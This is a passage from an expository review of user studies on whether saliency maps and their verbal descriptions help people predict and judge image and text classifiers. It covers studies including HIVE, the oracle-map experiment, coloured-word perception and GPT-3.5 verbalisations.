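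Across all groups, participants correctly predicted the network's answer for 79.4% of the photographs in which it correctly found the animal, but for only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. They expected the network to be correct in 67.3% of cases, when it was correct in 42.9%. Alqaraawi and colleagues had deliberately included many errors, and they caution that their design does not allow firm comparisons between types of outcome. They also noticed that maps for missed animals were nearly useless, because they highlight very little and cannot show which evidence was absent.

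The maps did change what people paid attention to. When participants were asked which features the network was sensitive to, 83.9% of the answers from those who had seen maps were things a map can highlight, such as legs, ears or an outline. The figure was 54.6% for those who hadn't seen maps, who more often mentioned colour, background or image quality. But focusing on these features was of little use for predicting how the network would classify the next photograph, and may even have distracted people from properties like contrast, which belong to the whole image and can't be highlighted in one place.

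### Dogs, leaves and foxes

The experiments in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* make it possible to compare situations in which maps help with one in which they don't. The researchers recruited 1,150 people online and analysed about 240 in each of three scenarios:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The network was biased and relied on the background, such as snow or grass, rather than on the animal.
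- **Leaves.** The network distinguished two plant families that people cannot tell apart by the shape of the leaf. They have to use details such as the veins or the edge.
- **Foxes.** The network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the photographs were ones it had got wrong.

Each participant went through three rounds. In each round they studied five images with the network's predictions, and then predicted its answers for seven new images. Maps appeared only during the study phase, so they could not leak the label in the test. One group saw no maps, and a control group saw maps of visually striking regions, computed from the photograph without any access to the network. Six other groups each saw maps from a different attribution method. The researchers measured usefulness as a ratio:

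$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\text{accuracy after } K \text{ training examples with maps}}{\text{accuracy after the same examples without maps}}$$

A value above 1 means that the maps helped. The averages over the three tests show the differences between scenarios:

| Accuracy in predicting the network | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No maps | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control maps | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
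| Simple gradients | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM improved people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points on huskies and wolves. Location is enough to solve this kind of problem, because anyone who sees the snow highlighted can guess the rule and apply it to the next photograph. Simple gradients helped much less, so the choice of method mattered here. The gains on leaves were smaller, about ten points at best, and simple gradients and SmoothGrad did slightly better than Grad-CAM. None of the six methods helped significantly with the foxes.

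The leaf result suggests that maps can do more than expose faults, since participants learned to predict a network that used legitimate features. They probably succeeded because the features were visible once pointed out. A person who sees heat along the edge of a leaf can inspect the edges of other leaves and find the difference. But when heat falls on a fox's ears, both species have ears, and the viewer still doesn't know which property of them mattered.

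The researchers tested a version of this explanation. For each method, they cut out the highlighted regions and used a standard measure of visual similarity to compare the regions from the two categories. The more similar the regions were, the less useful the maps were, and similarity was highest for the foxes. This correlation supports the explanation but doesn't rule out others, because it covers only three pairs of categories, which differed in many other ways too.

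### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

People can use a saliency map to decide whether to believe a network, as well as to predict what it will do. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested the maps for deciding whether to believe a network in *HIVE*, with 950 participants recruited online in groups of 50. They compared four kinds of explanation, including Grad-CAM, on photographs of bird species and everyday objects. They removed the category names so that people had to rely on the explanations instead of their own knowledge.

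In one task, participants saw a photograph and a map for the network's prediction, and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps for photographs of birds, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions but also 67.2% of the wrong ones. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on correct and wrong predictions, was 52.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. For everyday objects it was 57.8%. Participants also rejected fewer than half of the wrong predictions with each of the other three kinds of explanation.

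Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Their experiment can't show that the maps caused it, because there was no group without maps, and people might accept two-thirds of a computer's answers even without them. They left out such a group because, without names or maps, its members would have had no basis for their answers. Müller's review provides some of the missing evidence. It includes several studies in which adding maps made people agree with a network more often without making them more accurate.

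In their main task, Kim and colleagues showed participants four maps of the same photograph, one for each of four candidate categories, and asked which map belonged to the true category. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. For birds, participants who saw Grad-CAM maps chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network was right, but 26.4% of the time, close to chance, when it was wrong. They were better at identifying the category the network had chosen, and did so 53.6% of the time even when that category was wrong.

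People still valued the explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate than one with explanations before choosing it for a low-risk use, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk use. They rated their own understanding slightly lower after learning how they had done.

### Why faithfulness scores did not forecast usefulness

Researchers usually compare attribution methods with automated scores, since these scores cost little and need no participants. A common one, deletion, applies the erasure test to pixels. It removes pixels starting with those the map ranks as most important, and the faster the network's output falls, the better the score. If such scores predicted how useful a map is to people, there would be little need for user studies.

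In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, deletion scores, which measure faithfulness, did not predict how useful a method was to people. They did not indicate that saliency maps would fail in the fox scenario, and in the other two scenarios some of the least useful methods had some of the best scores. Kim and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation between automated scores and how confident people were in a prediction, but their scores measured whether the map highlighted the object, which is a different property from faithfulness. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later comparison of three methods by Kares and colleagues also found conflicting results, with questionnaires, performance tests and automated scores differing on which method was best.

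One reason is that the scores do not measure whether people can use the maps. Deletion tests whether the highlighted pixels affected the output, but not whether a person can turn them into a rule for the next image. The fox maps may have shown quite accurately where the evidence was. Müller adds that if a task does not depend on location, locating the evidence more accurately cannot improve performance on it, so the quality of the maps will seem not to matter.

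A saliency map's appearance also affects how much it helps people. Some methods highlight a smooth region and others scattered pixels, so a comparison between methods mixes differences in faithfulness with differences in how easy the maps are to read. On images of huskies and wolves, the simplest maps, measured by how well their image files compressed, tended to be the most useful. A method can therefore score worse on deletion and still help people more.

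Baer and colleagues separated these factors by making artificial maps that looked alike but differed in accuracy. They asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify a curve. The answer depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, and the map highlighted that stretch with 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% overlap:

| Overlap with the decisive stretch | Correct predictions (chance 50%) |
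|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Participants' accuracy fell significantly between 85% and 70% overlap, but hardly at all between 70% and 55%. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. So faithfulness does matter to people, and the earlier correlations don't show otherwise. But its effect may be concentrated in one part of the scale, and a small improvement elsewhere might not help anyone. Many participants stayed near chance even with perfect maps.

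### Do newer networks or expert users change the result?

These experiments were small and are now dated. Participants saw about a dozen examples of two categories, whereas a developer might study hundreds of maps over several weeks. Many participants were laypeople recruited online. The networks were convolutional designs from the mid-2010s, but many image classifiers are now vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and pass information between them.

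Studies from 2025 and 2026 answer parts of this objection. *Keypoint Counting Classifiers* (Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test of right and wrong predictions with transformer-based classifiers. The 51 participants rated their knowledge of AI at 3.7 out of 5 on average, and all attended a short lecture on the explanations first. With heatmaps, they accepted 85.7% of correct predictions but rejected only 35.5% of wrong ones. They were no better at rejecting wrong predictions with the paper's own method, which marks matching points on two birds. Knowing about AI evidently did not stop participants from accepting its mistakes, although few of them knew much about birds.

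A pilot study with 33 people in *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) had a somewhat better result. When participants judged whether a prediction about a bird was right, Grad-CAM gave the highest balanced accuracy of four methods, 64.6%, compared with 53.4% for the researchers' own method. When they had to pick the true species from four maps, 40.4% of their choices were correct, and 38.4% matched the network's prediction. Tomczyk and colleagues call the second figure simulatability, but it is a weaker test than the ones with dogs and leaves because participants were looking for the true species, not trying to predict the network's answer.

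| Judging whether a prediction is right | Participants | Balanced accuracy with heatmaps (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, birds | 50 online workers | 52.6% |
| Kim and colleagues, everyday objects | 50 online workers | 57.8% |
| Wickstrøm and colleagues, birds | 51 people who knew about AI | 60.6% |
| Tomczyk and colleagues, birds | 33 people, no AI experience required | 64.6% |

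The newer figures are higher, but they don't establish a trend. The studies used different classifiers and maps, and each person in the newer ones judged only three images per method in this task. All of the studies also hid the predicted category. This makes the test cleaner but less like ordinary use, where people can tell without a map that "flute" is the wrong label for a picture of a dog. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticizes *HIVE* for asking people for overly fine ratings and hiding information that some classifiers use. Those criticisms mainly concern explanations that match parts of an image to stored examples, not heatmaps.

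There is also little reason to expect transformers to make maps easier to use. Information moves between patches, so evidence credited to one part of a bird may have come from another. Tomczyk and colleagues tested five classifiers that explain their decisions by crediting parts of the image. After the researchers removed a part's pixels, between 62% and 108% of the evidence credited to that part remained. An explanation with this fault does not reliably show even where the evidence came from. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* also warns that in models that relate images to text, a heatmap shows what contributed to the match with a particular text, which is not the same as what mattered in the image.

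Some recent work has suitable participants but doesn't test whether they can predict what a classifier will do. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision said, for each of 60 maps, whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they trusted the classification. There is little evidence on other experts. Müller found only one study that compared levels of expertise in the subject of the images and two that looked at expertise in AI.

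The strongest remaining part of the objection is that the tasks are small. Alqaraawi and colleagues themselves recommend studies that last days or weeks, so that people can explore a whole dataset. The developers whose interviews Müller reviewed used maps similarly, to form a suspicion about a model and then test it. They also reported risks, such as settling on the first apparent fault after seeing a few examples and not looking for others.

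### When knowing where is enough

A recent success fits the pattern of the older ones. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about documents and highlights its evidence on the page. Participants reliably distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, and could often find the correct answer from the highlighted evidence alone. People can read a highlighted line on an invoice, so the highlight shows them what the evidence is as well as where it is.

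People can also tell what to conclude when a map highlights the snow behind the wolf or, with a little more effort, the edge of the leaf. But when it highlights the foxes' ears or the wrinkles on a face, they can find the right spot and still not know what to conclude from it. The evidence therefore supports using maps to find out which parts of an image a classifier used, but gives little support for using them to find out what it detected there or why it chose one category over another.

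This conclusion rests partly on hindsight, because Müller inferred what each task required from the published descriptions. She acknowledges that such judgements are open to interpretation. A stronger test, which she recommends for future research, would keep the task the same on the surface and vary only whether location is enough to solve it. More direct evidence comes from the studies in her review that added information about what the network had detected, for example by showing similar images from its training data. In all of these studies, people did better with the map and the added information than with the map alone, though researchers often design such studies to showcase the new method.

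## Why do people read the same saliency map differently?

A person may misjudge a classifier after studying a saliency map because the map is unfaithful, because it lacks the necessary information, or because the person misread it. To isolate misreading, researchers have shown people maps whose content the researchers controlled. They found that irrelevant properties, such as word length, affect how people read the colours, and that people tend to assume a classifier has the same reasons they would have had. Changing the display can correct some errors of perception, but there is no good evidence that it corrects these assumptions.

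### A map with the answer built in

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) recruited 43 people with some experience of machine learning and gave them two tasks based on developers' work. In the first, participants compared two networks that were supposed to detect trains and buses. One was trained on correct labels, and the other on images in which cars, vans and trucks were labelled "train or bus", so it was in effect a car detector. Participants studied 32 examples with both networks' predictions, then answered 12 questions about which network was more likely to be right about a particular image and three about which one a company should use at a station.

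In the second task, participants saw an image, a network's prediction for it, and a copy with a large blurred patch. They judged whether the blur would change the prediction.

Im and colleagues randomly assigned participants to seven groups of about six people each. One group saw no maps. The others saw SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or "oracle" maps, either with the examples only or throughout.

No attribution method produced the oracle maps. The researchers generated them from the networks' predictions and confidence and the objects in the picture, without using attribution scores or internal features. In the first task they followed three rules:

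- If a network detected a train or bus, its map highlighted a vehicle, or a rectangular area if the picture contained no vehicle.
- If it did not, its map highlighted some other object.
- If both networks made the same prediction, both maps highlighted the same object, more brightly for the more confident network.

If a picture shows a car and a tree, and one network's map highlights the car while the other's highlights the tree, the first network must have reported a train or bus, so it is wrong. Anyone who worked out the rules could answer all 12 questions about single images, which make up 80% of the total. In the blur task, the oracle maps highlighted the vehicle for positive predictions and random spots for negative ones, which was a strong hint but did not settle every case.

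| Correct answers | Choosing between networks | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| No maps | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, throughout | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, throughout | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, throughout | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the groups with maps differed significantly from the group without them after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. But the groups were so small that a real benefit of 15 percentage points could easily have gone undetected, so the study doesn't show that oracle maps are useless. People who could see the oracle maps throughout averaged 75.6%, which is more telling because the maps revealed most of the answers.

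Participants also described the networks in their own words. The main difference was that one network mistook cars for trains or buses. Five of the 12 participants who had seen oracle maps mentioned this, compared with one of the six who had seen no maps and three of the 24 who had seen other maps. Some people could therefore describe a network better without making significantly better decisions about single images.

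In the blur task, maps seem to have made descriptions worse. Blurring never turned a negative prediction into a positive one, and five of the six people without maps noticed this, compared with four of the 12 with oracle maps and three of the 24 with other maps. Im and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on individual maps and missed a simple pattern across the examples.

People interpreted the oracle maps very differently. One participant came close to recovering the rules, choosing network B whenever A's map highlighted a car. Another concluded that A used "things that have smooth lines" and B used a mixture of smooth lines and odd shapes. A third thought A looked for any coherent object, and a fourth thought B looked for "long horizontal smears".

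These maps followed their rules exactly and involved no attribution method, so the disagreement was a failure of communication. With an ordinary heatmap, the attribution method might be at fault, and a more faithful one might resolve the disagreement. Some of the communication failure may not carry over to real heatmaps, because participants apparently had to infer the rules themselves. Someone who thought a highlighted rectangle marked the place the network had relied on was reading it the way people normally read a saliency map. But users of real heatmaps often don't know exactly what the colours mean either.

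### Coloured words

Experiments with text are larger and allow finer measurements. Schuff and colleagues randomly coloured the words of 150 sentences from reviews and asked 50 online workers to rate, from 1 to 7, how important a given word had been to the model. Because the colours carried no information about any classifier, any systematic difference in ratings between words of the same shade came from the readers. The researchers fitted a statistical model to about 7,400 ratings to separate the effect of colour from those of other properties.

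Colour had by far the strongest effect on ratings. But among words of the same shade, people gave higher ratings to those that were longer (up to about eight letters), appeared in short sentences, or had a strongly positive or negative meaning. Ratings also rose gradually during the experiment. They depended too on how a word's colour ranked among the colours in its sentence, which suggests that people judge shades relative to one another. The effect of word length reappeared in a German experiment with 25 people and in a third experiment with real Integrated Gradients scores. The other effects were less consistent.

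In the German results, the statistical model uses a continuous scale on which one rating point is between 1.3 and 2.1 units wide. A capital first letter added 0.4 units, or about a quarter of a point. Writing the whole word in capitals added 1.9 units, or about one point, but with a large margin of error. Numerals received 1.4 units more than punctuation marks.

Some of this may be reasonable. Participants were asked about importance to the model, and a reader who doubts the map may sensibly fall back on other knowledge. One participant gave a full stop a 3 "even though the AI coded it as red color", because its importance made no sense to them. The effect of word length is harder to defend, and probably arises because longer words have a larger coloured area.

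Schuff and colleagues tested two corrections. Bar charts, which give every word a bar of the same width, removed the effect of word length almost completely. The other correction adjusted the colours in advance, using the distortion that the statistical model predicted for each word:

$$b = u(s, x) - u(s, x_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $u$ is the importance readers are likely to perceive, $s$ is the score, $x$ describes the word and its sentence, and $x_{\text{ref}}$ describes a neutral context. The software makes the colour paler when $b$ is positive and stronger when $b$ is negative. In three published examples, this correction removed between 84% and 100% of the predicted distortion. With real readers, it removed the upward drift in ratings but replaced the effect of word length with a different distortion that was just as strong. Most of the other effects remained after both corrections.

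A word's neighbours can also affect how important it seems to readers. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested whether the colour of "New" changes how important "York" seems. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random colours on Wikipedia sentences and 36 who saw SHAP scores from a language model. With random colours, a strongly coloured word on the left made the next word seem more important if the two formed a phrase and less important if they did not.

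The table gives the test statistic for each influence. A larger number means clearer evidence of an effect, not necessarily a larger effect, and a dash means the effect was not significant.

| Influence on the rating | Random colours | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| The word's own colour | 580.9 | 18.9 |
| Word length | 16.4 | 4.4 |
| Left neighbour, same phrase | 0.5 | – |
| Left neighbour, unrelated | 1.5 | – |
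| Right neighbour, same phrase | – | 1.1 |
| Right neighbour, unrelated | 0.5 | – |

The evidence for neighbour effects is much weaker than the evidence for effects of colour or word length, and the two experiments gave conflicting results on which neighbour matters. Jacovi and colleagues present the study as a "proof of existence" that context can distort a reading, and they did not test a correction. Their results raise the question of whether software should score whole phrases instead of single words.

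### Does the map fit the object?

People often begin reading an image's saliency map by checking whether the highlighted area fits an object. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked 90 people to each judge this for 60 imperfect Grad-CAM maps. For every map, participants saw nine versions with different display settings and selected all those that captured an outlined object. A third of the participants saw heatmaps, a third contour lines, and a third masks that showed only the pixels above a threshold.

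Participants accepted an average of 3.59 of the nine versions when the map spilled over the edges of the object, but only 2.41 when it covered too little. Suppose an object occupies 100 pixels, and one map highlights 400 pixels, including the whole object, while another highlights 25 pixels inside it. The usual measure of fit, which divides the shared area by the combined area, gives both maps the same score (100/400 and 25/100). People would probably accept the first map more readily, although three-quarters of its highlighted area is background.

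This leniency could hide a classifier's reliance on the background, which is the fault that saliency maps are best at exposing. The experiment doesn't show that this happens, because the researchers asked only about the fit, not about what the classifier would do.

The way a map was displayed also affected people's judgements. As the fit improved, acceptance rose almost twice as fast with heatmaps and contours as with masks. For one map of a polar bear, a participant who saw heatmaps accepted six versions, while one who saw masks accepted three. The participant who saw heatmaps seems to have ignored the darker areas around the bear, which a mask either shows in full or leaves out.

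### Readers supply their own reasons

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from its premises. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) gives the example of an argument that no birds can fly, because all birds are animals and no animals can fly. The argument is valid, but people reject it more often than the same argument about cats. A reader may similarly accept a saliency map's explanation because it looks sensible, or complete it with a reason of their own.

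Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turn this idea into a calculation. In their theory, people first assume that the classifier will decide as they would. They then compare its map with the maps they themselves would draw for each possible label, and update their belief using Bayes' rule:

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}, \qquad p(e \mid c, x) \propto \exp\!\big[-\lambda\,(1 - \mathrm{sim}_c)\big]$$

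Before seeing the map $e$, the reader believes with probability $P(c \mid x)$ that the classifier will give image $x$ the label $c$. The similarity between the map and the reader's own drawing for that label is $\mathrm{sim}_c$, and $\lambda$ controls how much differences between them count. Suppose a reader is 73% sure that the classifier will answer "toaster" and 27% sure of "quill". The map has a similarity of 0.3 to the reader's drawing for "toaster" and 0.8 to the one for "quill". With $\lambda = 2$, seeing the map lowers the reader's belief in "toaster" to about 50%. A reader who would have drawn the toaster differently would reach a different conclusion from the same map.

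To test the theory, Yang and colleagues asked 87 people which of two labels a network had given to each of 89 photographs. The network was wrong about 59 of them. Without maps, participants expected the network to choose the true label 73% of the time. Maps made them about 14 percentage points more accurate when the network was wrong and slightly less accurate when it was right. The theory's predictions, based on drawings from other participants, had a correlation of 0.86 with the average answers for each photograph and did better than those of a version that ignored the maps. But because the researchers averaged the drawings, they did not test whether the theory explains why individuals disagree.

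González and colleagues found a limit to belief bias. They trained a question-answering program to follow the absurd rule of finding the last word of the question in the text and giving that word as the answer. Participants tried to predict each answer and then saw the real one. Without highlighting, they predicted 16% of the program's answers, and 48% of the time they gave the correct answer to the question instead. They did not improve with practice. When they could see the ten words with the highest gradient scores, they predicted 69% of the program's answers and gave the correct answer only 6% of the time.

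So people will follow a saliency map even when it contradicts their expectations, but it is less clear whether they understood the program. The highlighting stayed visible while they made their predictions and may often have included the program's answer, so label leakage could explain much of the gain.

In a second experiment, participants used highlighted words to choose the better of two programs. When the alternative was the program with the absurd rule, they chose correctly 95% of the time with Integrated Gradients and 89% with simple gradients. When the alternative was a weaker but sensible program, the figures were 52% and 85%. In about half of the comments on Integrated Gradients in this harder comparison, participants complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant. González and colleagues point out that those highlights may have been the more faithful ones. If so, people did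 badly with them because they didn't look like the reasons a human reader would give.

The opposite error is also common. Müller cites evidence that people infer a network is correct when its map highlights informative areas. A map that covers the whole dog matches the map almost anyone would draw, so each viewer can assume the network recognises dogs the way they do.

### Would training or a better display help?

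General education about AI does not seem to be enough. In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* (Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, 2023), 410 people decided, with an AI's help, whether mushrooms were edible. Some also received attributions with example images, and some received a lesson on how the AI worked. The explanations improved people's decisions, but the lesson did not, and neither knowledge of AI nor of the subject made a difference. Participants in the oracle study had experience of machine learning and still disagreed about what the maps meant.

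Practice with feedback is more promising. In the question-answering experiment, people who saw highlighted words became more accurate after about 15 examples, while those who didn't see them did not improve. Exposure without feedback only made the ratings of coloured words drift upwards. None of these studies included a lesson in reading saliency maps, for example on what the scores are relative to or how to test a first guess on other inputs, so such a lesson could still work.

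A better display can help when the problem is visual, as the bar charts did with word length. But changing the colour scale doesn't add the reason missing from the map, and readers can still supply their own. A display that people accept more easily may even make matters worse. Zhao and colleagues built a prototype that predicts which display settings will lead people to judge that a map fits an object. A designer could use it to avoid a misleading display, or to make a doubtful map look convincing without changing its scores.

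Repeating the oracle study with more people and telling half of them the rules would show how much of the problem comes from a lack of instruction. If the half who knew the rules still missed many of the answers that the maps revealed, a legend explaining the colours would not be enough.

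## What is gained and lost when a saliency map is put into words?

Sentences avoid some of the problems with heatmaps and coloured words. A long coloured word can seem more important than it is because its coloured area is larger, which can't happen in a plain sentence. A sentence can also list the three words that mattered, so the reader doesn't have to find them among eighty. But it leaves out most of the scores, and a language model writing it may misreport the rest or add reasons that aren't in the map. In experiments, people have liked verbalisations and found them easy to understand, but have not consistently become better at predicting the classifier's output.

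### What a sentence has to preserve

Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, compared saliency maps and sentences directly. In their formal set-up, an explainer $e$, such as Integrated Gradients, takes a text $W$ and a classifier $m$ and produces a saliency map $S$ with one score per word. A verbaliser $v$ then turns the text and the scores into a written explanation $S_V$:

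$$e(W, m) = S, \qquad v(W, S) = S_V$$

A verbaliser lacks explainer-faithfulness if it describes a word as important when that word isn't in the text, or presents a word as evidence for the predicted label when its score counted against that label.

A sentence that listed every score would be accurate but unreadable. Feldhus and colleagues therefore measure coverage, the share of the total attribution that belongs to the words the explanation mentions:

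$$\text{Coverage}(S_V) = \frac{\sum_i |v_i|}{\lVert S \rVert}$$

Here the $v_i$ are the scores of the mentioned words, and $\lVert S \rVert$ is the sum of the absolute values of all the scores. In the review "A superb film, if slow", the scores were +2.0, −1.5 and +0.1, so $\lVert S \rVert$ is 3.6. A sentence that mentions only "superb" covers 2.0/3.6, or 56%, and one that also mentions "slow" covers 97%.

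A sentence can have high coverage and still mislead. "'Superb' and 'slow' both raised the score" also covers 97%, although it gets the direction of "slow" wrong. In their experiments, Feldhus and colleagues counted only positive scores, and by that measure "superb" alone covers 95%. A reader told only about "superb" would not learn that "slow" had almost cancelled it.

### Filling in a template

One of their two methods uses no language model. A program picks out important words and inserts them into prepared sentences, such as "The words … and … are most important." The difficult part is the picking, because the highest-scoring single words may mean little without their neighbours. The program works in four steps:

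1. It slides a window a few words wide along the text and collects groups of words. One search allows gaps between the words, and another accepts only unbroken phrases.
2. It calculates the average score per word in each group and discards groups below a threshold, which depends on the highest scores in that text. A variant sets the threshold using the standard deviation of the scores.
3. It adds the five highest-scoring single words, joins neighbours into longer phrases, and keeps roughly the top quarter by coverage.
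4. It inserts the surviving words or phrases into a template.

Suppose the words in "truly dreadful waste of time" score 0.3, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.6. The phrase "truly dreadful waste" averages 0.63 and passes, but "dreadful waste of" averages 0.57 and fails. The search that allows gaps can also find "dreadful", "waste" and "time", which average 0.67. The finished explanation might be "The phrase 'truly dreadful waste' is most important for this prediction."

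This system has the text and the scores and only copies words, so it can't invent or misinterpret anything, but its output is monotonous. *Towards Harnessing Natural Language Generation to Explain Black-box Models* (Mariotti, Alonso and Gatt, 2020) describes the same trade-off in other systems, where templates are easy to control but can sound unnatural and lack variety.

### Asking a language model

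For the other method, Feldhus and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the text with each word's score in brackets, as in "definitely (0.75) a (0.14) girl (-0.31) movie (0.15)". In the prompt, they named the predicted label and asked for a brief explanation based on the scores. They also told GPT-3.5 that the scores were calculated after the prediction, so the classifier had no access to them.

GPT-3.5 therefore had the scores, the full text and the label, but nothing from inside the classifier. Because participants would have to guess the label, the researchers removed it and similar words from the explanations. In news explanations with the label "Business", for example, they replaced "finance" and "the business world" with a placeholder. This prevents the most obvious label leakage, but a sentence such as "the reviewer enjoyed these aspects of the movie" still reveals the label.

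### Guessing the label

Ten people with a background in computational linguistics but little or no experience of explanation methods took part in the test. It used 80 film reviews, which the classifier had labelled positive or negative, and 120 news items, which it had assigned to one of four topics. Participants saw a text with one explanation, guessed the classifier's label, and rated the explanation from 1 to 7. All the explanations came from the same Integrated Gradients scores, except for one set, shown only with reviews, which came from a separate model that extracts important words. That set did worse than the heatmaps.

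| | Heatmap | Template | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews: correct guesses | 90.75% | 87.50% | 94.06% |
| Reviews the classifier got wrong | 74.49% | 63.90% | 84.65% |
| News: correct guesses | 79.83% | 79.50% | 77.60% |
| News the classifier got wrong | 70.17% | 69.37% | 64.53% |
| Reviews: ease of understanding | 4.35 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
| News: ease of understanding | 5.02 | 4.90 | 5.77 |

People found the GPT text much easier to understand in both tasks, but it helped them guess the classifier's label only for reviews. Both differences in accuracy are small, at about 20 answers out of several hundred. The news result is still worrying because the GPT text's whole shortfall against heatmaps came from the classifier's mistakes, where people most need an explanation. The classifier got 56 of the 120 items wrong, which implies that people guessed about 88% of its correct labels with heatmaps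 and 89% with GPT text.

High ratings did not mean that people had understood. When participants guessed a news label wrongly after reading GPT text, they still rated the text 5.10 on average for ease of understanding, slightly higher than the average rating for heatmaps across all news items.

The table has no column for people without an explanation, so it can't show how much each format helped. A rough substitute is the score of someone who knew the true label of every text and assumed the classifier was always right, which would have been 75% on reviews and 53% on news. Participants did better than that in every condition. However, some of the classifier's mistakes were probably on ambiguous texts that people would have misjudged in the same way even without an explanation. Participants also saw the explanation while they guessed, unlike in the experiments with huskies and leaves, so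 they didn't need to learn anything general about the classifier.

Feldhus and colleagues also trained a second language model to guess the label from the explanation alone. With templates, it was right 94% of the time for reviews and 92% for news, but with GPT text it was right only 81% and 69% of the time. They take this as confirmation that the GPT text was less faithful, but the comparison may be unfair. The GPT percentages correspond to whole numbers of the 80 reviews and 120 news items, and the template percentages don't, which suggests that the researchers tested the templates on a different set of texts. The texts chosen for the human test included an unusually large share of classifier errors.

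### What GPT-3.5 got wrong

In the most serious error that Feldhus and colleagues report, GPT-3.5 misquoted a review's "good premise" as a "bad premise", which reverses the evidence. Other changes were harmless, such as correcting a typing error or replacing "not reliable" with "unreliable". In a news example, the generated explanation presented "group" and "growth" as important, although they had some of the lowest scores in the text. In general, GPT-3.5 mentioned fewer of the top-scoring words than the templates did, and tended to skip function words whose importance would puzzle a reader. Leaving those words out makes an explanation more sensible but less faithful, and a user might want to know that a classifier relies on "the".

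GPT-3.5 also had trouble with negative scores, interpreting them correctly for all the news items but for only 72.5% of the reviews. If the predicted label is "negative sentiment", a word like "dreadful" has a *positive* score, because it supports the label. GPT-3.5 sometimes confused the two meanings of "negative" and wrote that the classifier had chosen "negative" because of high negative scores.

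Without being asked, GPT-3.5 sometimes expressed doubt about the prediction, for example writing that it was unclear why the classifier had chosen a topic. It did this for 55% of the classifier's mistakes on reviews and 23% of those on news, and almost never when the classifier was right. This may help explain the difference between the tasks. A participant who reads a negative review and learns that the prediction is puzzling can infer that the classifier said "positive". For a news item, the same hint leaves three possible topics. But the doubt comes from GPT-3.5's own reading of the text, so it is useful as a second opinion on the label but reveals little about how the classifier reached it.

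### Tables of features

Data in tables ought to be easier to put into words, because features such as "savings" and "duration of the loan" already have names. Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018), in *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*, tested templates on a neural network that decided credit applications. (NLG is natural language generation.) They showed 39 people a case in which the network refused credit to an applicant who, according to the data, deserved it. Sixteen saw a table of LIME scores, and 23 saw a text, generated from the same scores, that described the features in order of influence.

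People who read the text rated their understanding at 4.35 out of 5, compared with 3.63 for people who saw the table. Their answers to factual questions were mixed. When asked which features had favoured the applicant, people with the table were right 90% of the time and people with the text 64%. The favourable features were easy to pick out in the table because only the unfavourable ones had a minus sign, while in the text all four appeared only in the last sentence.

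The text was better for judging whether the decision had been close, because it stated that 81% of the total influence was towards refusal and 19% towards credit. Readers of the table could have worked out those percentages, but only by adding up nine long decimals. A verbaliser can thus do useful arithmetic for readers without adding evidence. With one decision and so few participants, the experiment can't show how often this happens, and Forrest and colleagues call it a scoping study.

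### Stories from SHAP values

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, wanted more than a list of influences, so they asked GPT-4 for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about why a model could have made its prediction. The prompt contained a description of the data, each feature's value and SHAP score, the prediction, and whether the prediction was correct. A bank explaining why it refused a loan would not know whether the prediction was correct, since nobody yet knows whether the applicant would have repaid.

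Lay participants judged a story to be a convincing interpretation of the prediction in 93.2% of cases. Data scientists agreed in 77.8% of cases, but only 38.9% of them felt that the stories increased their confidence in their own understanding. Five complained about unsupported assumptions, and one of them described a story as "postulating beyond the facts".

In a separate survey, 68 people answered questions about credit decisions, each question once with a story and once with a SHAP plot:

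| | Story | SHAP plot |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Predicting the effect of changing two features | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Choosing the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
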